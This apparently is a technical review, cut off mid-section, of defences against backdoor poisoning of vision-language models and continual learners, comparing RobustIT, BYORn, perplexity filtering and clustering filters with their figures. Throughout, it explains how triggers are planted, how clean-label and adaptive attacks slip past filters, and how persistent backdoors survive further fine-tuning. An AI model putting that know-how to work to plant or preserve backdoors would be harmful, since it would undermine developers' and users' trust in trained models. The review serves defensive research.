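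RobustIT and BYORn both protect a vision-language model during instruction tuning. RobustIT constrains what the model can learn from any sample, making it hard to connect a fixed pattern with a fixed answer, and doesn't try to identify poisoned samples. BYORn purifies the data during the training run that produces the final model, by flagging answers that are implausible under the pretrained model and replacing them with generated ones.

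### What RobustIT trains and what it freezes

*Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustIT, a defense for developers who adapt a large model without retraining most of it. The image encoder and the language model's transformer layers stay frozen. Training changes only the adapter, which passes image features to the language model, and the layers that convert words to vectors and back. The defender controls training but doesn't know the trigger or which samples carry it, and has no clean reference data.

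A model can learn a backdoor during fine-tuning even when most of it is frozen. With 1% of the data poisoned, the strongest attacks that Xun and colleagues tried still succeeded at least 97% of the time.

RobustIT adds two regularisers, which are extra constraints on training, each based on an observation by Xun and colleagues. The first is that moving a trigger, recolouring it or reordering its words makes an attack succeed much less often, whereas the model still processes ordinary photographs correctly after similar changes. The second is that some channels in a poisoned adapter, meaning individual numbers in the vectors that describe the image, respond unusually strongly.

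### Pulling altered inputs together

The first regulariser makes a second version of every image and every question. It changes the image's colours slightly or flips it from left to right, and it drops words from the question or replaces them with synonyms. It then penalises the model if the two versions produce different vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imc}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H_\psi(I)-H_\psi(A^v(I))\rVert_2^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert E_\phi(x)-E_\phi(A^t(x))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

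Here $I$ is the image, $x$ is the question, $H_\psi$ is the adapter, $E_\phi$ is the trainable word layer, and $A^v$ and $A^t$ are the random changes to the image and the text. RobustIT minimises the usual next-token loss plus $\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imc}}$, with $\alpha=2$ in the recommended setting.

Flipping the photograph of a dog moves the checkerboard from the upper left corner to the upper right. Suppose the adapter's output has only two numbers, one that responds to dogs and one that responds to the checkerboard. If the output is $(1.0, 0.8)$ for the original and $(1.0, 0.2)$ for the flipped image, the squared distance is $0.6^2=0.36$, which adds 0.72 to the loss. The dog adds nothing because the adapter recognises it equally well in both images.

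Training can remove this penalty either by making the second number small for both images, which weakens the backdoor, or by making it equally large for both, which keeps the backdoor and extends it to the other corner. The penalty is equally low either way, so the argument for this regulariser depends on brittle triggers being easier to ignore than to recognise in every form. The experiments support that assumption for the attacks tested. A trigger that survives changes of colour and a flip, such as a common object, would incur little penalty anyway.

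Flipping also has a drawback that rarely shows up in image captions. A model that gives an image and its mirror image the same vector can't tell left from right and will struggle with printed text. A developer fine-tuning a model to read documents or X-rays would need different alterations.

### Switching off the most active channels

The second regulariser limits how many channels the adapter can use. For each channel $d$, RobustIT averages the size of the visual features over the batch and gives the quietest channels the highest importance:

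$$b_d=-\,\mathrm{mean}\,|X_d|,\qquad g\leftarrow\beta g+(1-\beta)\,b$$

where $X_d$ contains the channel's values and $g$ is a running average whose momentum $\beta$ sets how slowly it changes. RobustIT keeps the fraction $\gamma$ of channels with the highest $g$ and masks the rest. If four channels have average sizes of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, it keeps the first two and switches off the others. (The paper's update rule adds the masked weights to the new ones, which would make them grow at every step. The intended operation is presumably multiplication by the mask.)

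Xun and colleagues describe this as suppressing channels that a trigger has activated, but the averages are unlikely to reveal a trigger. Suppose a trigger makes one channel ten times as active as usual. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the channel's long-run average is $0.99\times 1+0.01\times 10=1.09$, only 9% higher than without poison. About 85% of batches of 16 contain no poisoned sample. In the formulas, the features also come from the frozen image encoder, so the mask can't depend on anything the adapter has learned.

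The paper's own tests of $\beta$ also suggest this. At $\beta=1$ the running average never changes, so the mask keeps the channels it started with. Against VL-Trojan, an attack that optimises its triggers for instruction tuning, this fixed mask left an ASR of 8.0%, compared with 7.0% at the recommended $\beta=0.9$ and 81.9% without a defence. Tracking the activations therefore lowered the ASR by about one percentage point. Recomputing the mask from each batch alone, at $\beta=0$, lowered the ASR to 1.1% but also reduced caption quality. A simpler explanation for the mask's benefit is that an adapter with half its channels switched off has less capacity to learn a rare association.

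### RobustIT's results on captioning

The tests used the MIMIC-IT instruction dataset and Otter, a vision-language model whose language model has about 1 billion parameters. Xun and colleagues poisoned 1% of the samples, trained for three epochs and scored captions with CIDEr. The results on Flickr30k follow.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR, ordinary tuning | ASR, RobustIT | CIDEr, ordinary tuning | CIDEr, RobustIT |
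|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.1 | 54.1 |
| BadNets | Patch in a corner | 13.9% | 0% | 35.9 | 38.2 |
| SIG | Wave pattern | 26.7% | 0% | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Blended | Faint second picture | 90.6% | 0.8% | 34.5 | 38.7 |
| SSBA | Hidden, different in each image | 84.8% | 0% | 20.2 | 35.4 |
| FTrojan | Optimised pixels | 60.9% | 0.1% | 34.8 | 39.4 |
| TrojVQA | Image and text | 99.0% | 0.1% | 37.4 | 38.3 |
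| VL-Trojan | Optimised image and text | 97.2% | 3.4% | 38.9 | 41.3 |

On COCO, the ASR with RobustIT was at most 1.1% for every attack. A RobustIT model trained on clean data had an ASR of 1.0%, so the backdoors had almost no effect. The corner patch's weak result without a defense agrees with *BackdoorVLM*, in which a plain patch rarely worked at a poisoning rate of 1%.

The caption scores are harder to interpret. RobustIT gained 18 points on clean data but only 1 to 5 points under six of the seven attacks. The clean and poisoned datasets shared 99% of their samples, and the poison hardly affected the ordinary model's captions in those six cases. Some other difference between the runs probably explains the 18-point gain, so that gain is weak evidence that RobustIT improves captions.

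An ablation with VL-Trojan on COCO separates the two regularisers.

| Training | ASR | CIDEr | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 81.9% | 69.2 | 1,206 seconds |
| Altered inputs only | 3.3% | 67.1 | 1,359 seconds |
| Channel mask only | 8.0% | 74.8 | 1,203 seconds |
| Both | 0.6% | 74.4 | 1,373 seconds |

Altering the inputs provides most of the defense against the backdoor but lowers CIDEr by about two points, which the mask recovers. Together they add 14% to the training time, less than the second training run that BYE needs. With both parts active, the defense is also fairly insensitive to its settings. Keeping 30% or 80% of the channels instead of half left the ASR at 0.9% and 2.3%, and changing $\alpha$ to 1 or 3 left it at 1.5% and 0.8%.

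All of this comes from one small model. As with BYE and SafeCLIP, the developers also chose the settings using known poison.

### A relative that pushes two views apart

A defence from April 2026 also compares each image with an altered copy but penalises the model for giving the same answer to both. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, mask, scramble or overwrite a random region covering 1% to 5% of the image. They argue that a clean caption varies a little after such a change, whereas a backdoored model repeats the attacker's answer exactly. Their loss has four parts:

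$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{cv}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$$

The patch term pulls the internal features of the two images together, much as RobustIT does. The cross-view term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cv}}$ is the cosine similarity between the two sets of next-word probabilities, so minimising it pushes the predictions apart. The entropy term penalises overconfident predictions, because minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cv}}$ could otherwise make the predictions extreme.

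The cross-view term separates clean from poisoned samples less well than the argument suggests. Suppose "dog" and "cat" are the only possible words, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a clean image and 0.85 for its altered copy. The cosine similarity between the two distributions is 0.998. If the model gives the attacker's word a probability of 0.99 in both views of a poisoned sample, the similarity is 1. The loss therefore penalises confident correct words nearly as much as the attacker's answer.

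Fang and colleagues tested six attacks that made OpenFlamingo, another open vision-language model, mention a banana, using COCO captions with 5% of the data poisoned. The defence reduced ASR from 97–99% to 27–59%. When the training data was clean, it lowered CIDEr from 98.9 to 89.4. Results on Otter and BLIP-2 were similar, with an ASR of 31–60% under the defence.

A trigger that works a quarter to a half of the time is still useful to an attacker, and these results are much weaker than RobustIT's. The poisoning rate was five times higher and the training setup differed, which may explain part of the gap. In Fang and colleagues' ablation with a patch trigger, the feature term alone lowered the ASR from 98% to 66%, adding the cross-view term lowered it to 54%, and adding the entropy term lowered it to 49%. The largest drop came with the feature term, although they call the cross-view term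 the core of the method.

### How BYORn replaces answers during training

Sabolić, Oršić and colleagues presented *BYORn* ("Bootstrap Your Own Responses") at ICML 2026. They observe that a poisoned answer often makes little sense given its image and question, and that a pretrained model can recognise this. During fine-tuning, BYORn identifies such answers and replaces them with ones the model generates.

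If a patched image of a dog has the answer "A banana.", BYORn would replace the answer with something like "A dog." The patch stays in the image, so the model trains on it with a correct answer. DiSP rewrites answers for the same reason, but it starts from a model that has already learned the backdoor and rewrites the whole dataset. BYORn tries to keep the backdoor from forming and rewrites only the answers that look wrong.

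Missed samples also do less harm when the defence replaces answers than when it deletes samples. Suppose 100 training images carry the patch and the defence catches 90 of them. If it deletes those 90, the remaining 10 all have the attacker's answer, "banana", so the patch predicts that answer perfectly. If it correctly replaces the answers for those 90, only 10 of the 100 patched images still say "banana". A model that learns these proportions would give the attacker's answer about a tenth of the time when it samples its output, and rarely when it always picks the most likely word.

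Using a pretrained vision-language model as the judge solves the timing problem that BYE leaves unsolved, because the model can assess an answer before the first update. The model must have been clean when the developer downloaded it. If the attacker published it with a backdoor, it could rate the attacker's answer as plausible.

Because the pretrained model never changes, a developer could compute its scores for a fixed dataset before training. The scoring is therefore less of an advance for training-time purification than it first appears. BYORn can replace answers during training, without a separate pass to build a clean dataset. However, a replacement from a model that is still learning can introduce that model's errors into its own training.

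Sabolić and colleagues also justify *BYORn*'s training objective theoretically. They show that its gradient matches that of an estimated upper bound on the clean risk, $R_c$, which is the model's average loss over all the clean data it might encounter. Lowering this bound limits the clean risk, even though the defender can't tell which training samples are clean.

This kind of bound doesn't by itself rule out a backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning has one too. If a share $\epsilon$ of the data is poisoned, the average loss over all the data is

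$$R_D=(1-\epsilon)R_c+\epsilon R_b\quad\text{and therefore}\quad R_c\le\frac{R_D}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $R_b$ is the loss on poisoned samples, which can't be negative. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the clean risk is at most about 1% higher than $R_D$, the quantity that ordinary training minimises. A model can meet this bound and still have a perfect backdoor, because inputs without a trigger say nothing about inputs with one. Protection has to come from breaking the link between trigger and answer, and the bound mainly supports the claim that doing so need not ruin clean performance.

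In experiments, BYORn consistently made models more resistant to backdoors while preserving their performance on clean tasks, with a better trade-off than earlier defences. It also remained effective against attacks designed to get around it. Sabolić and colleagues state that existing defences fail when models generate open-ended text, but RobustIT's near-zero ASR on captions, which are open-ended, conflicts with this.

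### Measuring plausibility with log-perplexity

A standard measure of how unexpected an answer is to a language model is its log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$s(y\mid I,x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,I)$$

where $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens and $p_0$ is the pretrained model's probability. A filter could flag every answer whose score exceeds a threshold.

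Suppose the pretrained model is given the patched dog and the question "What is in this picture?", and assigns the three tokens of "A dog." probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. Their negative logarithms are about 0.51, 0.69 and 0.11, so the log-perplexity is $1.31/3=0.44$. For "A banana.", the middle token's probability might be 0.0005, with a negative logarithm of 7.60. This raises the log-perplexity to $8.22/3=2.74$, about six times as high.

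The next table adds three answers that are harder to classify. The probabilities are invented but not extreme.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog." (clean) | 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.44 |
| "A banana." (poisoned) | 0.6, 0.0005, 0.9 | 2.74 |
| Stock refusal of nine tokens (poisoned) | 0.01, then 0.95 for the rest | 0.56 |
| Description of twenty tokens with "banana" in place of "dog" (poisoned) | 0.0005 once, 0.6 for the rest | 0.87 |
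| Specialist's answer in technical terms (clean) | 0.2 throughout | 1.61 |

A threshold of 1 would catch "A banana." but miss the refusal and the long description. Only the first word of a refusal is unexpected, because the rest is a familiar formula, and in a long description the other words dilute the effect of the wrong one. The threshold would also flag the specialist's answer.

Summing the logarithms instead of averaging them would give the refusal a total of about 5, while an ordinary clean description of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, would total about 10. Scoring only the least likely token would separate the five answers in the table, but names, dates and rare words in clean answers can be just as unlikely as "banana".

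Developers fine-tune a model because it doesn't yet give the answers they want, so the most useful training answers, like the specialist's, are often the ones it rates least plausible. Replacing them would do the same harm as DiSP's rewriting of a hospital's reports.

Poisoned text can even be more predictable than clean text. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, a 2023 paper on text-only models, used a language model to write poisoned answers. These answers generally had low entropy according to a language model, so the fine-tuned model could learn them more easily without damage to its other abilities. If people wrote the clean answers and a model wrote the poisoned ones, a log-perplexity filter could flag a larger share of the clean data than of the poisoned data.

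### Poisoned answers that fit the picture

An attacker can also avoid false answers. In a clean-label attack, the patched photographs do show bananas, so the pretrained model scores the answer "A banana." as plausible. If the defence flagged the sample anyway, the model would replace the answer with the same one, because the picture shows a banana. Neither the score nor the replacement weakens the link between the patch and the word.

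Recent attacks on vision-language models exploit this. According to *CBV*, also presented at ICML in 2026, earlier attacks were easy to detect because they altered the answers so that they no longer matched the image. *CBV* uses an image-generation model to produce natural-looking poisoned samples without that mismatch.

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against CBV and eight other attacks on the fine-tuning of vision-language models. CLIPScore filtering caught 7.6% of the CBV poison, and VDC caught 8%. Both removed clean samples at a similar or higher rate. CLIPScore filtering caught more than 14% of the poison in only one of the nine attacks, VL-Trojan.

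These figures show that poison often passes a test of whether image and text match, but they don't measure log-perplexity. CLIP compresses a whole answer into one vector, so an advertisement after a correct caption may barely change the match score, whereas a language model would give the extra sentence a very low probability. Li and colleagues show that CBV's poison is hard to spot, but they don't show that it does much damage in their setup, since its attack metric was only 4.4% without a defence.

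Attackers can also adapt the output to each image when the trigger is present. *Phantasia* (2026) compares such an attack with the earlier AnyDoor attack under a defence that blends the input with other pictures and looks for answers that stay the same. AnyDoor was easy to detect because it kept producing similar text, while Phantasia's answers changed with the picture and didn't stand out.

This weakens the assumption behind Fang and colleagues' cross-view loss that a backdoored model repeats itself. It also makes implausibility a less reliable signal, since an answer that mentions what is in the picture contains many words that are likely under the pretrained model. Sabolić and colleagues wrote only that poisoned answers are often implausible. BYORn's resistance to adaptive attacks suggests that attackers can't always remove this signal, but it is absent when a poisoned answer is correct.

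### RobustIT and TraceGuard on MP-Nav

RobustIT doesn't evaluate answers, so making them plausible doesn't help an attacker get past it. Li and colleagues tested this with MP-Nav, the concept-confusing attack that CLIPScore filtering and VDC missed entirely.

| Defence | Attack metric | Clean accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 88.3% | |
| RobustIT | 0% | 51.5% | −36.83 points |
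| TraceGuard | 0.7% | 74.2% | −14.17 points |
| Deletion with known labels | 0.3% | 71.2% | −17.17 points |

RobustIT and TraceGuard stopped the attack about equally well, lowering the attack metric by 94.33 and 93.67 points respectively, but RobustIT lost more than twice as much clean accuracy. The last row shows the result of deleting as many samples as TraceGuard did, chosen using the true labels. It suggests that about 17 points of clean accuracy depended on the poisoned samples themselves, and that RobustIT lost roughly 20 more.

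MP-Nav needs no trigger, so RobustIT's original rationale doesn't fully explain its success here. The changes in colour and orientation may have disrupted whatever the poisoned images had in common. Or the model may have learned less from all of the fine-tuning data, which would lower both columns. The size of the clean loss makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

Li and colleagues developed TraceGuard, the competing method, and their result covers only one attack on one task. But it differs sharply from the captioning tests, where RobustIT appeared to have no downside. In this case, a developer with a fixed dataset would do better with TraceGuard. RobustIT's advantage is that it could run on data that arrives a little at a time, because it needs only the current batch and a running average, while TraceGuard has to rank the whole corpus.

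## Purifying each new task in continual learning

A developer who updates a model every month never has the whole corpus to rank. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a defence that cleans each new set of data as it arrives, using only that set and a frozen image encoder. The paper tests the defence only on image classifiers, and no equivalent seems to exist yet for models that learn from images and text.

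Such a defence is worth its cost only if a backdoor learned in one update survives the later ones. Many backdoors don't.

### Forgetting and how developers prevent it

Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks. In the strict version, the developer has only the current task's data $D_k$ and starts from the weights that the previous task left behind, $\theta_{k-1}$:

$$\theta_k=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

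Nothing in this loss refers to earlier tasks. A training step of size $\eta$ on the new task changes the loss on an old one by roughly

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{old}},g_{\text{new}}\rangle$$

where each $g$ is the gradient of that task's loss. When the two gradients point in opposite directions, the old loss rises and the model loses what it had learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They often measure it on Split CIFAR-10, which divides the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each.

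Developers have three main ways to prevent forgetting. Regularisation methods penalise changes to important weights. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), for example, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_k(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\theta_i^{*}$ is a weight's value after the earlier tasks and $F_i$ estimates how much those tasks depend on it. Replay methods rely on a replay buffer. Dynamic expansion adds a small new module, called an expert, for each task and freezes the old ones.

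### What further training does to a backdoor

A backdoor is an association stored in the weights, so a model can forget it like any other. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (USENIX Security 2025), Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted backdoors in the first task of Split CIFAR-10 and then trained on the other four. With Learning without Forgetting, a regularisation method, three ordinary attacks had an average attack success rate of 73% to 75% over the five tasks, and the rate declined as new tasks arrived. With a replay method, the attacks stopped working on one picture of a dog at the second, third and fourth tasks.

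Two attacks designed to persist had an average ASR of 90% and 92%, and their rates stayed roughly level. They require the attacker to alter the training code or control the training on one task, not just poison data. After Guo and colleagues adapted one of the attacks to I-BAU, a method for repairing backdoored models, I-BAU lowered that attack's ASR only from 90% to 88%.

Ordinary and purpose-built backdoors differ in the same way in text-only language models. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, made three small models refuse to answer when a sentiment-classification prompt contained a trigger. They then fine-tuned the models on clean sentiment data, then on programming and mathematics. On LLaMA3.2-1B, an ordinary trigger's ASR fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and to 2% after the second. A purpose-built trigger still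 worked at least 99% of the time on all three models after both rounds.

For CLIP, the best evidence comes from BadCLIP++ (Liang and colleagues, February 2026). They poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs (0.3%), trained OpenAI's released CLIP on the full set, and then tried to remove the backdoor by training on clean data. CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP are repair methods that add altered images or captions to this clean training. The table gives the ASR in percent.

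| Attack | Before | Clean fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 97.0 | 64.5 | 17.1 | 38.8 |
| Faint second picture | 99.6 | 57.9 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Warped image | 98.4 | 32.5 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 92.5 | 89.6 | 1.6 |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 96.3 |

These tests involve one round of further training, not a sequence of tasks, and the strongest form of the attack assumes that the attacker controls the original training run. BadCLIP++ did weaken when Liang and colleagues put the model to a different use by training a new classifier on its frozen image vectors. Its ASR fell to 87% on ImageNet and 48% on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.2% and 23% for the plain patch.

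BadCLIP++ also got past most defences that act on the training data or the training run. The neighbour-based filter DAO caught 68% of the poison, and VDC caught 58% while flagging 29% of the clean pairs. SafeCLIP lowered the ASR to 0.4%, but clean accuracy was only 15%. RoCLIP left the ASR at 97%, although it had suppressed the same attack in Li and colleagues' tests. The difference suggests that RoCLIP's protection depends heavily on the training setup.

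A backdoor can remain after further training even when the ASR is low. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) took models that three leading repair methods had apparently cleaned, then briefly fine-tuned them on data with a few poisoned samples. The ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while models that had never had a backdoor largely resisted the same fine-tuning. A continual learner could receive such samples in any later task, so a faded backdoor may return with much less poisoned data than it took to plant.

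### How protection against forgetting can protect a backdoor

Lin and colleagues argue that each way of preventing forgetting can also preserve a backdoor. If the model has learned one, the EWC penalty discourages changes to the weights that carry it whenever the old tasks also depend on those weights. If poisoned images enter the replay buffer, the model trains on them again with every new task. If an expert learns a backdoor before the developer freezes that expert, no later update can remove the backdoor.

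Experiments support parts of this argument. In a small network that Guo and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, the weights moved less than half as far from task to task under the regularisation method EWC as under the replay method A-GEM (3.93 against 9.52 on their measure). But their persistent attack survived about equally well under both kinds of method. In one set of tests, the average ASR was 90.6% for regularisation and 90.7% for replay, so a backdoor can evidently last even when the weights move further.

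Replay can preserve a backdoor even when the replay buffer contains no poisoned examples. Cui and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning their backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B model on programming and mathematics.

| Fine-tuning | ASR | Sentiment accuracy | Programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| All weights, replaying clean sentiment data | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
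| Part of the model frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

The replayed sentences had correct labels and no trigger. Replaying them preserved both the model's skill at the old task and the backdoor attached to that skill. But two weaker triggers faded to between 0% and 29% on the larger models despite the same replay. Clean replay therefore seems to help a backdoor survive if the attacker has tied it closely to the task, and to do little for one that conflicts with the task.

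A developer can address this by removing the poison before the model learns from it. Switching to another method of preventing forgetting wouldn't solve the problem, and using none would also sacrifice the model's older skills.

### Looking for two groups in every class

Lin and colleagues assume that about 5% of each task's images may be poisoned. The defender has only the current task's data but knows which classes it should contain. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet maps every image $x$ to a unit vector $u(x)$. All tasks share this frozen encoder, so its scores are comparable from one task to the next.

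The filter begins with a label check. If a task should contain only birds and cats, it flags any image labelled "airplane". For each remaining class $C$, it then uses k-means clustering to divide the images into two groups, choosing centres $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x\in C}\lVert u(x)-\mu_{z(x)}\rVert_2^2,\qquad z(x)\in\{a,b\}$$

where $z(x)$ is the group of image $x$. The filter also calculates the share $r$ of images in the smaller group and the average distance of each group's images from its centre. It assumes that a common trigger pulls poisoned images close together, so it flags the more compact group and keeps the more scattered one.

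K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class. To avoid deleting half of a class that has two natural varieties, the filter keeps the whole class if $r$ is above 0.35 and the class has at most 1.5 times as many images as the median class. The filter checks size because an attacker who relabels images adds them to the target class, which makes it larger. It also skips classes with fewer than ten images.

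In this example, a class has 100 images labelled "cat", which is also the task's median class size. The group sizes below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Contents of the class | Group sizes | $r$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cats and 20 patched images with false labels | 78 and 22 | 0.22 | Flag the 22 if they are more compact |
| 100 clean cats, indoors and outdoors | 55 and 45 | 0.45 | Keep all 100 |
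| 100 clean cats, including many similar close-ups | 75 and 25 | 0.25 | Flag the 25 close-ups |
| 60 clean cats and 40 patched cats | 60 and 40 | 0.40 | Keep all 100 |

Suppose the group of 22 in the first row contains 19 poisoned images and three real cats. If the group's average distance from the centre is 0.35, compared with 0.60 for the other group, the filter flags all 22 images. Its recall is 95% and its false removal rate is 3 out of 80, or about 4%. If relabelling had increased the class to 160 images, 60 of them poisoned, $r$ would be 0.375. The filter would still split the class, because 160 is more than 1.5 times the median.

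The third row shows that the filter can flag a quarter of a class that contains no poison. The fourth row shows how an attacker can evade the filter. In a task of ten such classes, 40 patched cat images are only 4% of the data, and because their labels are correct, the class doesn't grow. *Attack On Prompt (2024)* studies this kind of attacker, who supplies the images for a single class and can't change their labels.

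### Warming up and recovering flagged images

After filtering, the developer adds a new expert for the task, made up of one small layer and a linear classifier. The classifier receives a vector $h(x)$ that combines the shared encoder's output with the small layer's. The expert first goes through a warm-up of five epochs on the kept images only. Unlike SafeCLIP's warm-up, this one comes after the filtering and prepares the expert to judge the flagged images.

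The next step tries to recover some of those images. For each one, the method asks all the experts trained so far for a prediction and takes the most confident answer as a pseudo-label $y'$. It then checks this label by comparing two gradients of the classifier's loss. One comes from the flagged image and the other from a prototype, the average image vector of class $y'$. The method accepts the label if

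$$1-\cos\left(g(x),\,g_{\text{ref}}\right)<\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed threshold, set at 0.4 or 0.5 in different experiments.

The gradient check is simpler than it sounds. It uses only the row of classifier weights that belongs to class $y'$, for which the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$g(x)=\left(p_{y'}-1\right)h(x)$$

where $p_{y'}$ is the predicted probability of that class. The factor in brackets is a negative number for both the image and the prototype, so it cancels in the cosine. What remains is the similarity between $h(x)$ and the prototype's vector. The method is checking whether the image looks like other members of its proposed class.

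Suppose a patched truck image has the vector $(0.9, 0.3)$, the truck prototype is $(1,0)$ and the cat prototype is $(0,1)$. If an expert labels the image "truck", the cosine is 0.95 and the discrepancy is 0.05, so the method accepts the label. If the trigger causes an expert to label it "cat", the discrepancy is 0.68 and the method rejects the image.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this cancellation gives no evidence of a separate gradient signal. In one of their plots, the gradient score separates samples better than a feature distance does, but the two scores use different features, so the plot can't show that gradients help.

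The expert then trains for one more epoch on the kept and recovered images. A recovered truck keeps its patch but now has the right label, as in DiSP. The pseudo-labels are still a risk. In a test with 10% poison, many wrong labels had discrepancies above 0.4, but some were lower. The method also uses the old experts, so one that learned a backdoor before the developer froze it could supply confident wrong labels for later tasks.

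### Choosing an expert for each input

A user's image arrives without a task number, so the model must choose an expert. Picking the most confident one is dangerous, because a trigger can make a backdoored expert extremely confident. Lin and colleagues instead recompute the class prototypes after training and pick the expert whose nearest prototype is closest to the image:

$$i^{\star}=\arg\min_{i}\;\min_{j}\;\lVert S^{i,j}-u(x)\rVert_2$$

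Here $S^{i,j}$ is the prototype of class $j$ in task $i$. A small patch barely changes $u(x)$, so a patched image of a truck should still go to the expert trained on trucks. In one test on Split CIFAR-100, choosing the expert by distance instead of confidence cut the ASR from 1.47% to 0.07% and lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point.

### Results on three sequences of tasks

Lin and colleagues used Split CIFAR-10 (five tasks), Split CIFAR-100 (ten) and Split Tiny-ImageNet (twenty), and poisoned 5% of the data in each task. They compared their method with 11 others. Among these, DER++, ER-ACE and GEM store old examples to prevent forgetting, AIR is a continual defence against manipulated inputs, and SAM-FT and AIBD are backdoor defences. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate (ASR), in percent, with a white square in the corner as the trigger. Every entry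 comes from a single training run.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 94.7 / 33.6 | 33.0 / 40.7 | 72.5 / 22.1 |
| ER-ACE | 93.1 / 52.1 | 58.8 / 0.8 | 64.7 / 1.0 |
| GEM | 93.7 / 47.2 | 75.3 / 2.5 | 81.3 / 2.9 |
| AIR | 45.3 / 58.6 | 67.3 / 68.8 | 54.8 / 79.7 |
| SAM-FT | 71.1 / 9.7 | 40.7 / 11.2 | 67.8 / 9.5 |
| AIBD | 58.5 / 44.2 | 27.3 / 54.7 | 42.3 / 55.1 |
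| Lin and colleagues | 99.1 / 0.4 | 90.9 / 0.1 | 91.2 / 0.2 |

The method kept the attack success rate at 1.2% or lower and clean accuracy above 91% against two attacks designed for continual learning, including one of Guo and colleagues' persistent attacks.

The gaps are large, but the new method had an advantage because it trained for six epochs per task and the others trained for one. Some baseline figures also look unreliable. Plain fine-tuning scored 39% on clean CIFAR-100 but 74% on the poisoned version, which should be no easier. Under one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, DER++ and another method have the same accuracy and ASR to two decimal places. The new method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 also varies, from 99.1% in the main comparison to between 92% and 94% in a test of its settings that used the same attack and poisoning rate.

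An ablation on CIFAR-100, which averages three seeds, is better evidence of what each part contributes.

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.2% | 0.08% |
| Without recovery of flagged images | 91.4% | 0.14% |
| Without filtering or recovery | 89.9% | 27.5% |
| With filtering and recovery, without separate experts | 35.0% | 0.10% |
| DER++ | 42.9% | 35.8% |

Most of the accuracy comes from the frozen encoder and separate experts, which score 89.9% without any defence. Filtering accounts for nearly all of the drop in ASR. The recovery step appears to add almost nothing, but in a second ablation on the same dataset and attack, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 90.7% when recovery was added. That test was still choosing experts by confidence at that point, which may explain some of the difference. A developer could reasonably leave recovery out until someone explains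 the discrepancy.

### Do poisoned images form a group of their own?

The filter depends on clean and poisoned images lying apart in the encoder's space. Lin and colleagues state this as a condition on the distance $\Delta$ between the two groups' centres:

$$\Delta>\sigma_c+\sigma_p$$

where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_p$ bound the spread of the clean and the poisoned images. They derive a guarantee that, with enough samples, the two clusters match the two populations. But the proof establishes only that the estimated centres stay apart. It doesn't follow that every image lands in the right cluster, or that the poisoned cluster is the more compact one, which the filter needs in order to delete the right images.

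The compactness assumption may not hold, because the white square covers less than 1% of a CIFAR image and the frozen encoder has never trained on it. The encoder should therefore place patched trucks near other trucks, as TraceGuard's encoder placed the patched dog among dogs. In a ten-class task, the images falsely labelled "cat" come from up to nine other classes and could easily be more scattered than the real cats. The filter would then keep the poisoned images and flag the real cats, the same reversal that made BYE delete clean data.

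The low ASR suggests that this didn't happen often, but the label check may explain much of that result. In a diagnostic test on CIFAR-10, the attacker's target class belonged only to the first task, so in every later task a poisoned image with that label would fail the check whatever it looked like. If the main tests also used one target class throughout, the clustering had to find poison in only one task out of five, ten or twenty. The clustering or another part of the method must still have worked in that task, because with an average ASR of 0.07% over ten tasks, no single task's ASR could exceed 0.7%.

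All three attacks in the main comparison change the labels, so the poisoned images look out of place in their class even without a trigger. A clean-label attack would not provide this clue. Attackers can also target the separation directly, and Zhu and colleagues cite two such attacks in their 2026 paper on unlearning. Lin and colleagues list stealthier triggers and adaptive attackers as limitations of their tests.

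### When most of a task is poisoned

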